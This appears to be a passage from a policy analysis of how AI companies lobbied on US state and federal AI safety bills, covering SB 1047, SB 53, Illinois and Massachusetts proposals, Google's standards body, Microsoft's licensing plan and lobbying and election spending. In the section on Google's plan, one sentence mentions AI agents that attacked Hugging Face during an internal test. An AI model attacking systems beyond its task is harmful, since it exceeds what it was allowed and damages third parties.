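Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for AI's national security risks. He added that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers out of California. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual example of it. Google and Meta also objected in letters to Wiener, with Meta mainly concerned about open-source development. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on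 behalf of start-ups.

In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to have the state punish companies only after harm occurred, rather than police their precautions in advance. After he accepted some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company wasn't certain. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes this position as more cautious than Anthropic's later support for SB 53. The table therefore lists it as mixed. Counting it as support would raise the total to 13 of 20.

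On 26 August Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, citing his long support for regulating risky technology. His company xAI was just over a year old and trailed on most benchmarks, but it reported that month that an early version of Grok-2 had beaten Anthropic's best model in users' votes. On that measure xAI was close to being a leader, and Musk's support would fit the pattern.

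Musk had also sued OpenAI three weeks earlier, and he may have liked a law that troubled OpenAI even if it would trouble xAI as much. But the rival-cost explanation requires the rule to cost the rival more, and this bill probably wouldn't have. OpenAI already had a written safety framework and people to carry it out, while xAI was building a very large data centre in Memphis and would soon have trained models expensive enough for the bill to cover. Musk may simply have believed what he wrote.

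OpenAI's and Google's opposition fits the theory better than it fits the pattern. In the earlier two-firm example, a leader loses from a rule that raises every firm's costs equally. Both companies may have expected SB 1047 to work that way, or to expose them more than others because their models were the most widely used. If so, they were acting in their commercial interest, and it is wrong to assume that leaders usually gain from safety rules.

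### Opposition before a law and praise after it

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, replaced most of SB 1047's mandates with disclosure requirements. It left out third-party audits, which Wiener predicted could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

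Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, which it had eventually given cautious support. It also said that the new requirements would formalise its existing practices and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. By that account, the law was not a promising way to raise its main competitors' costs, because they would have had to change little.

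The endorsement gave a different competitive reason. It said that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This matches the motive for enforcement in the earlier race models. The endorsement also welcomed the exemption for start-ups, which a company hoping to keep them out of the market would have disliked. But it warned that the computation threshold might miss some powerful models, and so favoured wider coverage at the frontier.

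OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments. Broadband Breakfast lists OpenAI among the companies with concerns about the bill, and Meta lobbied against it. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step toward harmony with federal policy, and a Meta spokesperson told KQED it was "a positive step" toward balanced regulation.

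Praise at that stage is weak evidence of support. The company can no longer stop the law, and praising it may help with the regulators who will enforce it. Changes made during drafting may also have won over some opponents, but they would probably have said so before the governor's decision, as Anthropic did. Andreessen Horowitz did not change its position. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the law made allowances for start-ups but said that regulating how AI is developed risked squeezing them out and entrenching the biggest companies. His argument is the rival-cost explanation from the rivals' side, although most start-ups fall below the law's revenue threshold.

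New York's RAISE Act followed a similar sequence. In June 2025 Jack Clark said that Anthropic had no official position on the bill but worried that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. A leading firm trying to burden new entrants would have had no reason to raise that objection. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version in December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and asked Congress to act. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had attacked the bill as another harmful state law.

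### A shield from liability

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified for the bill and said that this approach reduced serious risks while letting the people and businesses of Illinois use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that a transparency law should hold developers accountable and not excuse them from liability.

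Both companies would have received the same protection and would have had to do little more to get it, since they already published safety reports. Anthropic therefore opposed a bill that would have benefited it directly. If testimony against one's own interest deserves more weight, this opposition is among the better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

Anthropic probably opposed the shield because it thought the shield was bad policy, or because opposing it suited the company's reputation for caution. A commercial motive seems less plausible. Under the theory of rivals' costs, Anthropic would gain from leaving every developer liable if it thinks its models are safer than its competitors', because liability costs most to the company most likely to cause a disaster. But the advantage would be small, since a catastrophe on that scale is unlikely in any one year and the damages could exceed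 what a developer is able to pay. OpenAI's support needs less explanation, because most companies want less exposure to lawsuits.

### The Massachusetts evaluations

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) announced on 23 July 2026 that the Senate had passed a package containing AI provisions, funding for housing and university research, and scooter safety rules. Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) reports that the AI provisions would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The reviews would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. The House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree, and Healey's own version of the package had no such provision.

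Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and it asked for a uniform standard like that of Illinois. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* put Google on the same side as OpenAI, so Google's entry in the table is based on a press report, not on a statement from Google.

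Fowler's comparison is accurate, since a Massachusetts evaluator would judge the model's dangers as well as whether the company had followed its own safety plan. OpenAI's warning about delay is harder to assess. The state could not block a release because of a review, so any delay would come from preparing for the review or from a company's reluctance to release a model while an unfavourable report was pending. The bill's sponsors might have wanted the second kind of delay.

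Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal goes a little beyond its June framework, because the proposal would have required outside reviews more often. However, the proposal did not include the power to block a model, which Anthropic's leaked federal draft would later make very hard to use. Anthropic has thus favoured strict rules on outside evaluation and been more guarded about government orders.

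A version of the rival-cost explanation could account for the split. In this version, the firm that can comply most cheaply supports the rule, whatever its rank. If Anthropic were better prepared for frequent evaluations than OpenAI and Google, the competitors it has most reason to worry about, it could gain an advantage over both. Nobody has published what such reviews would cost each company, so this explanation is untested. It also does not predict which side leaders and laggards will take, since a trailing company with good evaluation staff should support the Massachusetts proposal and a leading one without them should oppose it.

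### What the leaders accept

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on SB 315, the Illinois law that requires annual third-party audits. Fernandez said that the law matched the testing leading companies already did voluntarily and would set a baseline for all of them, according to a press article reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews. The article suggests that the largest companies may benefit from requirements that smaller AI firms would find harder to meet. But WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the law applies to models that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue. Small firms therefore don't have to meet its requirements.

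The two companies differ over how strict the rules should be. Both have accepted duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and let an auditor check compliance. Anthropic has also supported independent judgments of danger and defended liability after a disaster, while OpenAI has resisted both. But on SB 1047, Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm had occurred. The simple explanation doesn't account for these positions, because it predicts that leaders will want rules but not how strict they will want them to be.

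### Trade groups

Companies can oppose a bill through trade groups without being named themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, KQED reports. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, also objected to the audits in Illinois's SB 315, arguing that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, told *Wired* that the law would force companies to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards".

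This does not show that Google opposed SB 315. A trade group may act on the view of its most active members or its staff, and a member that disagrees may not think the issue is worth a public dispute. The scores therefore exclude trade group positions, so the table probably understates opposition. Google has only two scored positions, and Microsoft has none.

Trade groups also make it harder for each burdened firm to leave the lobbying to the others. Through its dues, a lagging firm that would never have hired its own lobbyist in Springfield helps pay for one. Membership lets a leading firm seek good terms with a legislature while its association argues against the bill.

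The groups don't always win. The Computer & Communications Industry Association testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May. Broadband Breakfast reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill anyway.

### State laws against a federal one

Companies have disagreed over who should write the rules as well as what the rules should say. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt the ban. Andreessen Horowitz also backed it, but Amodei opposed it in a *New York Times* essay, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard instead.

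OpenAI's position was less definite. In March it had asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and in May Altman told a Senate committee that complying with fifty sets of rules would be very difficult. Neither statement endorsed a ten-year moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

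President Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), which described the effort in June as stalled in the courts.

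The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require large developers to undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months and, in exchange, bar states for three years from regulating how models are built. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A company might support a bill like this for the audits or for the freeze on state rules, so its support would be little evidence of whether it favors binding safety rules.

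The draft was then split into eleven bills, with the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said at the same event that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. This is a legislator's summary of what companies want, and he named no company. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, which suggests that it wanted different terms, though it may also have wanted a text that could attract Republican votes.

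OpenAI has complained about inconsistency among state laws more than about almost anything else, and Anthropic has also said that it would prefer federal rules. If leaders wanted to burden smaller competitors, they should favor differing state laws, because following many sets of rules is largely a fixed cost. They probably object because revenue thresholds make the state safety laws fall mainly on large developers, which would pay the added compliance costs themselves.

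OpenAI and Anthropic differ over what to do until Congress acts. OpenAI wants the states to copy one moderate model, and Lehane told *Wired* that the company was promoting laws like SB 315 elsewhere. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York together have about 40 percent of the American AI market, WTOP News reports, so similar laws in all three would come close to a national standard without a federal law. Anthropic has encouraged states to go further than one another, as it did in Massachusetts. A strict state law puts the same duty on every developer that sells there, so the two companies are not disagreeing about which firms to cover.

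### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards, license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. It could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

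Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation and other issues, and promised to keep working with California's leaders. The table lists this as a partial welcome because Cuéllar singled out the part of the report closest to Anthropic's own proposals and endorsed no particular recommendation. If Anthropic supported the shutdown power, it could have said so, and it had special reason to be clear because its leaked draft would have stopped states from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

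Supporters were more specific. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside AI audits, agreeing that heavy spending on AI research should qualify a company as a large developer whatever its revenue. That change would close the gap SB 53 leaves for rich laboratories with little revenue. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

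Bills based on the recommendations would be stricter than any American law in the table and would give OpenAI, Google and Meta specific terms to support or oppose. Their effect would also depend on the outcome in Washington, since the FRONTIER Act's July text would displace many of them, while its November outline would let the stricter ones stand.

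## Google and Microsoft, which sell more than AI models

Google went against the leader-laggard pattern on both bills for which it was scored, and Microsoft took no position clear enough to score. Both are established companies with other large businesses, so a rule that helped their AI models could still hurt the rest of the company. In the quarter to September, Microsoft's Azure cloud service brought in $33.2 billion and Google Cloud, which includes Google's office software, brought in $30.7 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in August, nearly all of it from models, was equivalent to about $16 billion a quarter.

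### Products that sell alongside models

Two products are complements if people who buy more of one also buy more of the other, like printers and ink. Cloud services complement AI models, because a company that uses models more also needs more storage, databases and computing. When model makers compete and prices fall, a cloud company benefits no matter which one wins.

Owning a cloud business changes how a leader views a rule. In the earlier two-firm example, suppose the leader's cloud business also earns 20 from each unit of model use, whichever firm made the model.

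| Rule | Units sold by both firms | Leader's profit on its model | Cloud earnings | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Adds 6 per unit to both firms' costs | 46 | 784 | 920 | 1,704 |
| Adds 3 per unit to the leader's, 9 to the follower's | 46 | 961 | 920 | 1,881 |
| Fixed cost of 300 each, both firms stay | 50 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Fixed cost of 500 each, the follower leaves | 40 | 1,100 | 800 | 1,900 |

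The 3-and-9 rule still adds 61 to the leader's profit on its model. But customers buy four fewer units, which costs the cloud business 80 and leaves the company worse off. The rule stops being profitable for the company once the cloud business earns about 15 a unit, half of what the leader earns on each unit of its own model. Driving the follower out of the market brings no net gain either. These results assume that the leader hosts everyone's customers. If it hosted only half, the rule would remain profitable until the cloud business earned about 30 on each unit it hosted.

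A cloud company with no model of its own would lose from every rule in the table except the fixed cost of 300, which changes neither the price nor the number of developers. The complementary-products argument therefore implies that diversified incumbents will tolerate reports and audits that every developer can afford, and resist rules that raise the price of AI or reduce the number of firms selling it.

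The argument is weaker for search and office software. Google's search engine gains when Google builds better models into it, but loses when people ask ChatGPT instead. An AI agent that writes reports and fills in spreadsheets could replace some of Microsoft's software. A diversified incumbent has the same motive as any other firm to welcome a rule that slows such competitors down.

### Liability, staff and antitrust

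Selling many products also exposes a company to more liability. Google puts its Gemini models into search, email and phones, so a law that made developers liable for any harmful output would cover all those products. Fines based on total revenue also rise with sales that have nothing to do with AI. If Microsoft's revenue continued for a year at the pace of its latest quarter, the maximum European fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $11 billion, even if the model at fault had earned almost nothing.

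But a large company may already employ the people it would need to comply with a safety law. In 2023 Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and had reviewed about 600 sensitive uses of AI. If each of those employees cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $105 million. That is ten times the cost of the compliance programme assumed earlier for a frontier developer, but only about 0.03 percent of Microsoft's current revenue.

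Antitrust law makes both companies wary of joint action. One federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and another ruled in April 2025 that it had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business. The court's remedies in the search case restrict the contracts through which Google distributes its Gemini app. If Google privately agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to delay new models, it would invite another antitrust case.

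Government supervision can reduce that risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given a federal agency authority over them. An industry safety body might get similar protection if Congress created it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed an industry-funded body that would have experts evaluate high-risk models, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Korean news site iNews24.

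### Google's standards body

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Developers would fund it, a federal department such as Commerce or Energy would oversee it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A private body could pay enough to hire AI experts, which government agencies struggle to do.

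Every frontier model developer would become a member of the FARO. Google would start with the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations and soon replace it with a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each member would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a substantially new model, attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly.

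An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework, using a standard set of documents. The company could correct faults before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Audits of whether the models were safe would come after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

Pielemeier and colleagues point out that the attestation is a certification by the company and does not give the government power to block a release. Google's descriptions differ on how binding the system would be. The white paper likens the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The proposal also specifies no fines, so it lies between a binding safety rule and a voluntary commitment.

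Google's plan has two other gaps. Its initial definition of a dangerous model covers cyberattacks and weapons but not loss of human control, which Anthropic's framework includes. The attestation also comes only before a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test.

The terms of the Massachusetts proposal explain Google's opposition better than Google's rank among AI firms does. Google wants confidential annual audits of procedures, whereas the proposal calls for more frequent, public reviews of the models themselves. Google also says it has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, though it thinks the federal government should lead on national security.

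Other details fit the rival-cost explanation. Unlike the American laws, Google's plan has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would have to join, help pay for the FARO, and obey rules that its established competitors had helped write. This arrangement comes close to the control over entry that Stigler described. Google doesn't explain how members would share the cost, which could matter a great deal to a start-up.

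Google also asks Congress to require AI services to mark their output with hidden watermarks "like SynthID", Google's own technology. Such a rule could raise rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described. A developer that had no watermark would have to build one or adopt someone else's, and users of an open-weight model could often switch the watermark off. But the rule would also help people recognise faked images, and Google recommends an industry-wide standard, C2PA, alongside SynthID.

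For ordinary products, Google opposes new regulatory regimes that duplicate existing law. It wants the law to address harmful outputs, not how companies build their models. It supports some new duties, such as requiring chatbots to remind children that they are not people. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, criticises where the company draws the line. This division clearly benefits Google commercially, because most of its AI products would fall under existing law with a few additions, and only its most advanced models would be overseen by the FARO.

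### Slower development and open weights at Google

In September, Demis Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist, backed Amodei's call for slower development. He wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", and he cited Google's proposed standards body as a response to the same problem, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’*. But Google's June proposal contains no limit on the speed of development. It would have the FARO's board balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has often described missing out on AI's benefits as the larger danger, according to Business Standard.

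Hassabis may be more worried than the company's policy staff, or he may have endorsed a general direction because it committed Google to little. A diversified company can also hold both views without contradiction, because slower frontier progress would leave Google with plenty of AI to sell through search and cloud services, while frequent public reviews would create work and embarrassment now.

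Google's decision to join July's industry statement in support of open weights, a few days late, is easier to explain. Its cloud business can host other developers' open models, and Google publishes its own smaller Gemma models while keeping Gemini closed. The white paper asks developers to protect "unreleased" weights, which leaves them free to publish. Google also gains when Anthropic, a closed competitor, succeeds, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

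### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft's best-known proposal was stricter. In May 2023, a week after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed the idea and called for a new agency to run it. A developer of a highly capable model would have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the risks, and have internal and outside experts test the model. There would be further checks during development and monitoring after release.

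Data centres that tested or ran such models would also need licences, with requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and perhaps compliance with export controls. Their operators would in some cases have to know who their customers were, a principle borrowed from banking. They might also have to report any use of computing large enough to suggest that someone was training a powerful model.

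Microsoft stood to profit from these rules. It had built a data centre in Iowa only for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and it sold access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure. Licences for models would have burdened OpenAI's competitors, while licences for data centres would have favoured cloud companies with security staff. A business that could not get a data-centre licence could have rented space from one that had it, which would have created customers for Azure.

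Microsoft responded to this objection by writing that a licensed operator need not be a large cloud company, that developers would still have several suppliers, and that a developer could build its own data centre. It also wanted the licences to cover only a small number of models. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, its president, Brad Smith, asked a Senate subcommittee later that year for some of the same duties, including emergency brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. But small operators might have found the security requirements much harder to meet than large ones, and Microsoft published no estimate of what the requirements would cost.

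### The changed bargain with OpenAI

In 2023 Microsoft had good reason to think like a leader, because its AI business depended on OpenAI's models. The two companies have since loosened their ties. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up control over OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Under terms Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud company, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft may use OpenAI's technology until 2032, but others may now license it too. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

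Microsoft still has a great deal at stake in OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Microsoft also owned 24 percent of OpenAI at the end of September, down from about 27 percent after the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft a fifth of its sales revenue, though neither company has confirmed that figure. If a delayed release cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, Microsoft could lose up to $200 million from those payments alone.

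Microsoft now also competes with OpenAI. The new terms allow this, and Sweezy (2026) reported in June, in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, that Microsoft has built its own frontier models. In November 2025 it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. If customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic but stayed on Azure, Microsoft would lose some income and gain some.

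### Nadella's case against a few winners

Satya Nadella's statements in 2026 fit this mixture of interests. In January he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could become a speculative bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and rich countries, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). On 14 June he published an essay warning against an economy in which every company gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

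Later that month Nadella argued that AI should become a commodity, so standardised that buyers care mainly about price, according to Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026). He also promoted Copilot Cowork, a cheaper Microsoft product that lets customers choose among model suppliers, and criticised companies that made dire predictions about security and jobs to justify limitless growth, according to Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella Has a Warning for AI's Biggest Players*. He came close to making the complementary-products argument himself, since cheap, interchangeable models would leave Microsoft's cloud and software as the products worth paying for. The Decoder suggests he was worried that models were becoming interchangeable more slowly than he had hoped, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building products around theirs.

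On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Nadella said that AI must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", where alignment means making AI act as people intend, and he supported embedded evaluators. He also wanted both closed and open models to thrive, and companies to keep control of their own knowledge without depending on one supplier.

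The passages Hindustan Times quotes from that post don't mention licences. Microsoft doesn't seem to have withdrawn its 2023 proposal, and Pielemeier and colleagues still treated it as the company's main policy statement in November 2026. They also quote Smith's complaint that the present patchwork amounts to "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Microsoft may therefore still want licences. If so, that would be hard to reconcile with Nadella's wish for many suppliers, because licensing could reduce their number.

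Pressure from competition regulators may also explain Nadella's emphasis on choice. By early 2024, American, British and European authorities were examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. That February, Microsoft promised that developers who used Azure could sell their models directly to customers and take their data to another cloud company, as Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported. A company under this scrutiny would want to be seen supporting many model makers, even if it preferred to rely on one.

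### Nvidia's simpler interest

Nvidia, whose chips power most of the AI industry, gains when developers build more, whichever one leads. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that no company should be asking the government for more AI regulation, according to Business Standard. He is also wary of a uniform slowdown, iNews24 reports. A limit on the pace of AI development would directly threaten some of Nvidia's orders, because developers buy its chips to train new models. Microsoft is less exposed because, during a slowdown, customers could keep using existing models and paying for the cloud services that run them.

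This difference helps explain why Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing and Huang did not, though both signed the open-weight statement on its first day. Nvidia competes with other chip makers, and its profits depend little on how its own AI models rank. Huang's position can therefore be predicted from Nvidia's sales, but not from the leader-laggard pattern.

### Which market the rivals are in

The rival-cost explanation can fit Google and Microsoft if "rivals" means the companies they compete with where they earn most of their money. In 2023 licences for data centres could have raised costs for Azure's smaller competitors. In 2026 a rule that left only two or three model makers would strengthen the firms whose agents might replace Microsoft's office software. The problem is that a company with so many products has some interest that matches almost any position.

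The complementary-products argument is narrower, and Google's plan mostly supports it. The plan accepts reports and procedural audits, postpones stricter tests and lets developers publish weights. Its lack of a revenue test is an exception, because the cost of membership could keep out some new developers whose models would bring in cloud customers. Microsoft's current preference for many suppliers also fits the argument, but its 2023 request for model licences doesn't, unless Microsoft cared little about the number of developers while it had OpenAI's models to sell. Politics is a competing explanation for the move away from licences, because OpenAI's 2026 policy papers don't propose them either, and OpenAI has no comparable cloud business to explain the change.

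A bill to license data centres, but not models, would help separate the two explanations. Licences would make computing more expensive and reduce the use of AI, which would give cloud companies a reason to object. But if licences were much harder for smaller cloud companies to get than for Microsoft and Google, the two might gain enough of those companies' customers to support the bill.

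## Lobbying, election spending and studies of industry influence

Lobbying and election advertising cost money, so spending might be a more reliable guide to what companies want from safety rules than policy papers are. Companies that lobby the US government must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on, and election committees must file their own financial reports.

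### Lobbying totals

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures for the four largest companies are Bloomberg's, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Tech Oversight Project. The second-quarter figures come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a political reform group, and the third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

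| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | Nearly 6 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.6 | About 3 | – |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | Below 3.53 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | No more than 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The 2025 entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are upper limits on their lobbying spending. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI had never spent more than $1 million in a quarter before 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

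Published totals for lobbying spending differ. Issue One counted $16.62 million for Alphabet in 2025, according to Raw Story, a quarter more than Bloomberg did. For the third quarter of 2026, the Project On Government Oversight put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two used the lobbying law's. Small differences between companies' totals are therefore weak evidence that one spent more than another.

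The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The quarterly figures match both totals. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's second-quarter spending was 26 percent above its first, which implies about $1.56 million for the first quarter. OpenAI's rise of roughly 18 percent implies $1.02 million for the same quarter.

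These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in its record third quarter, equal to about 17 minutes of revenue at its August rate. Lobbying budgets also reflect how many disputes a company has in Washington. Meta spends the most, but some of its lobbying concerns children's online safety, where Issue One says the company sought legal immunity for the industry.

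Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but seldom its position. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes this point about the third-quarter filings. Anthropic listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act and export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and OpenAI listed AI safety oversight. OpenAI could have listed that subject whether it wanted stricter oversight or none. It also listed antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, which it probably supported, because a company is unlikely to lobby against its own protection. Such protection would remove one legal obstacle to the coordinated slowdown Amodei proposed.

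Evidence of which side each company took has to come from other sources, which are not always consistent. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* lists OpenAI and Google among the companies that pushed for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but OpenAI's public statements that spring stopped short of endorsing one.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

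Election spending reveals more, because a committee must name the candidates it supports or opposes. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates' campaigns. It has a Democratic affiliate (Think Big), a Republican affiliate (American Mission) and a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

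*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

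Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, called for a "consistent national regulatory framework for AI" in the statement released with its first advertisements (Leading the Future, 2025). It wants this framework to replace state rules (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, didn't mention AI. The group spent $750,000 on Gober's primary and $500,000 on the primary of Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). It also spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat in Illinois (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

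Its main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. One advertisement accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and linked him to the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the Bankman-Fried claim inaccurate. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

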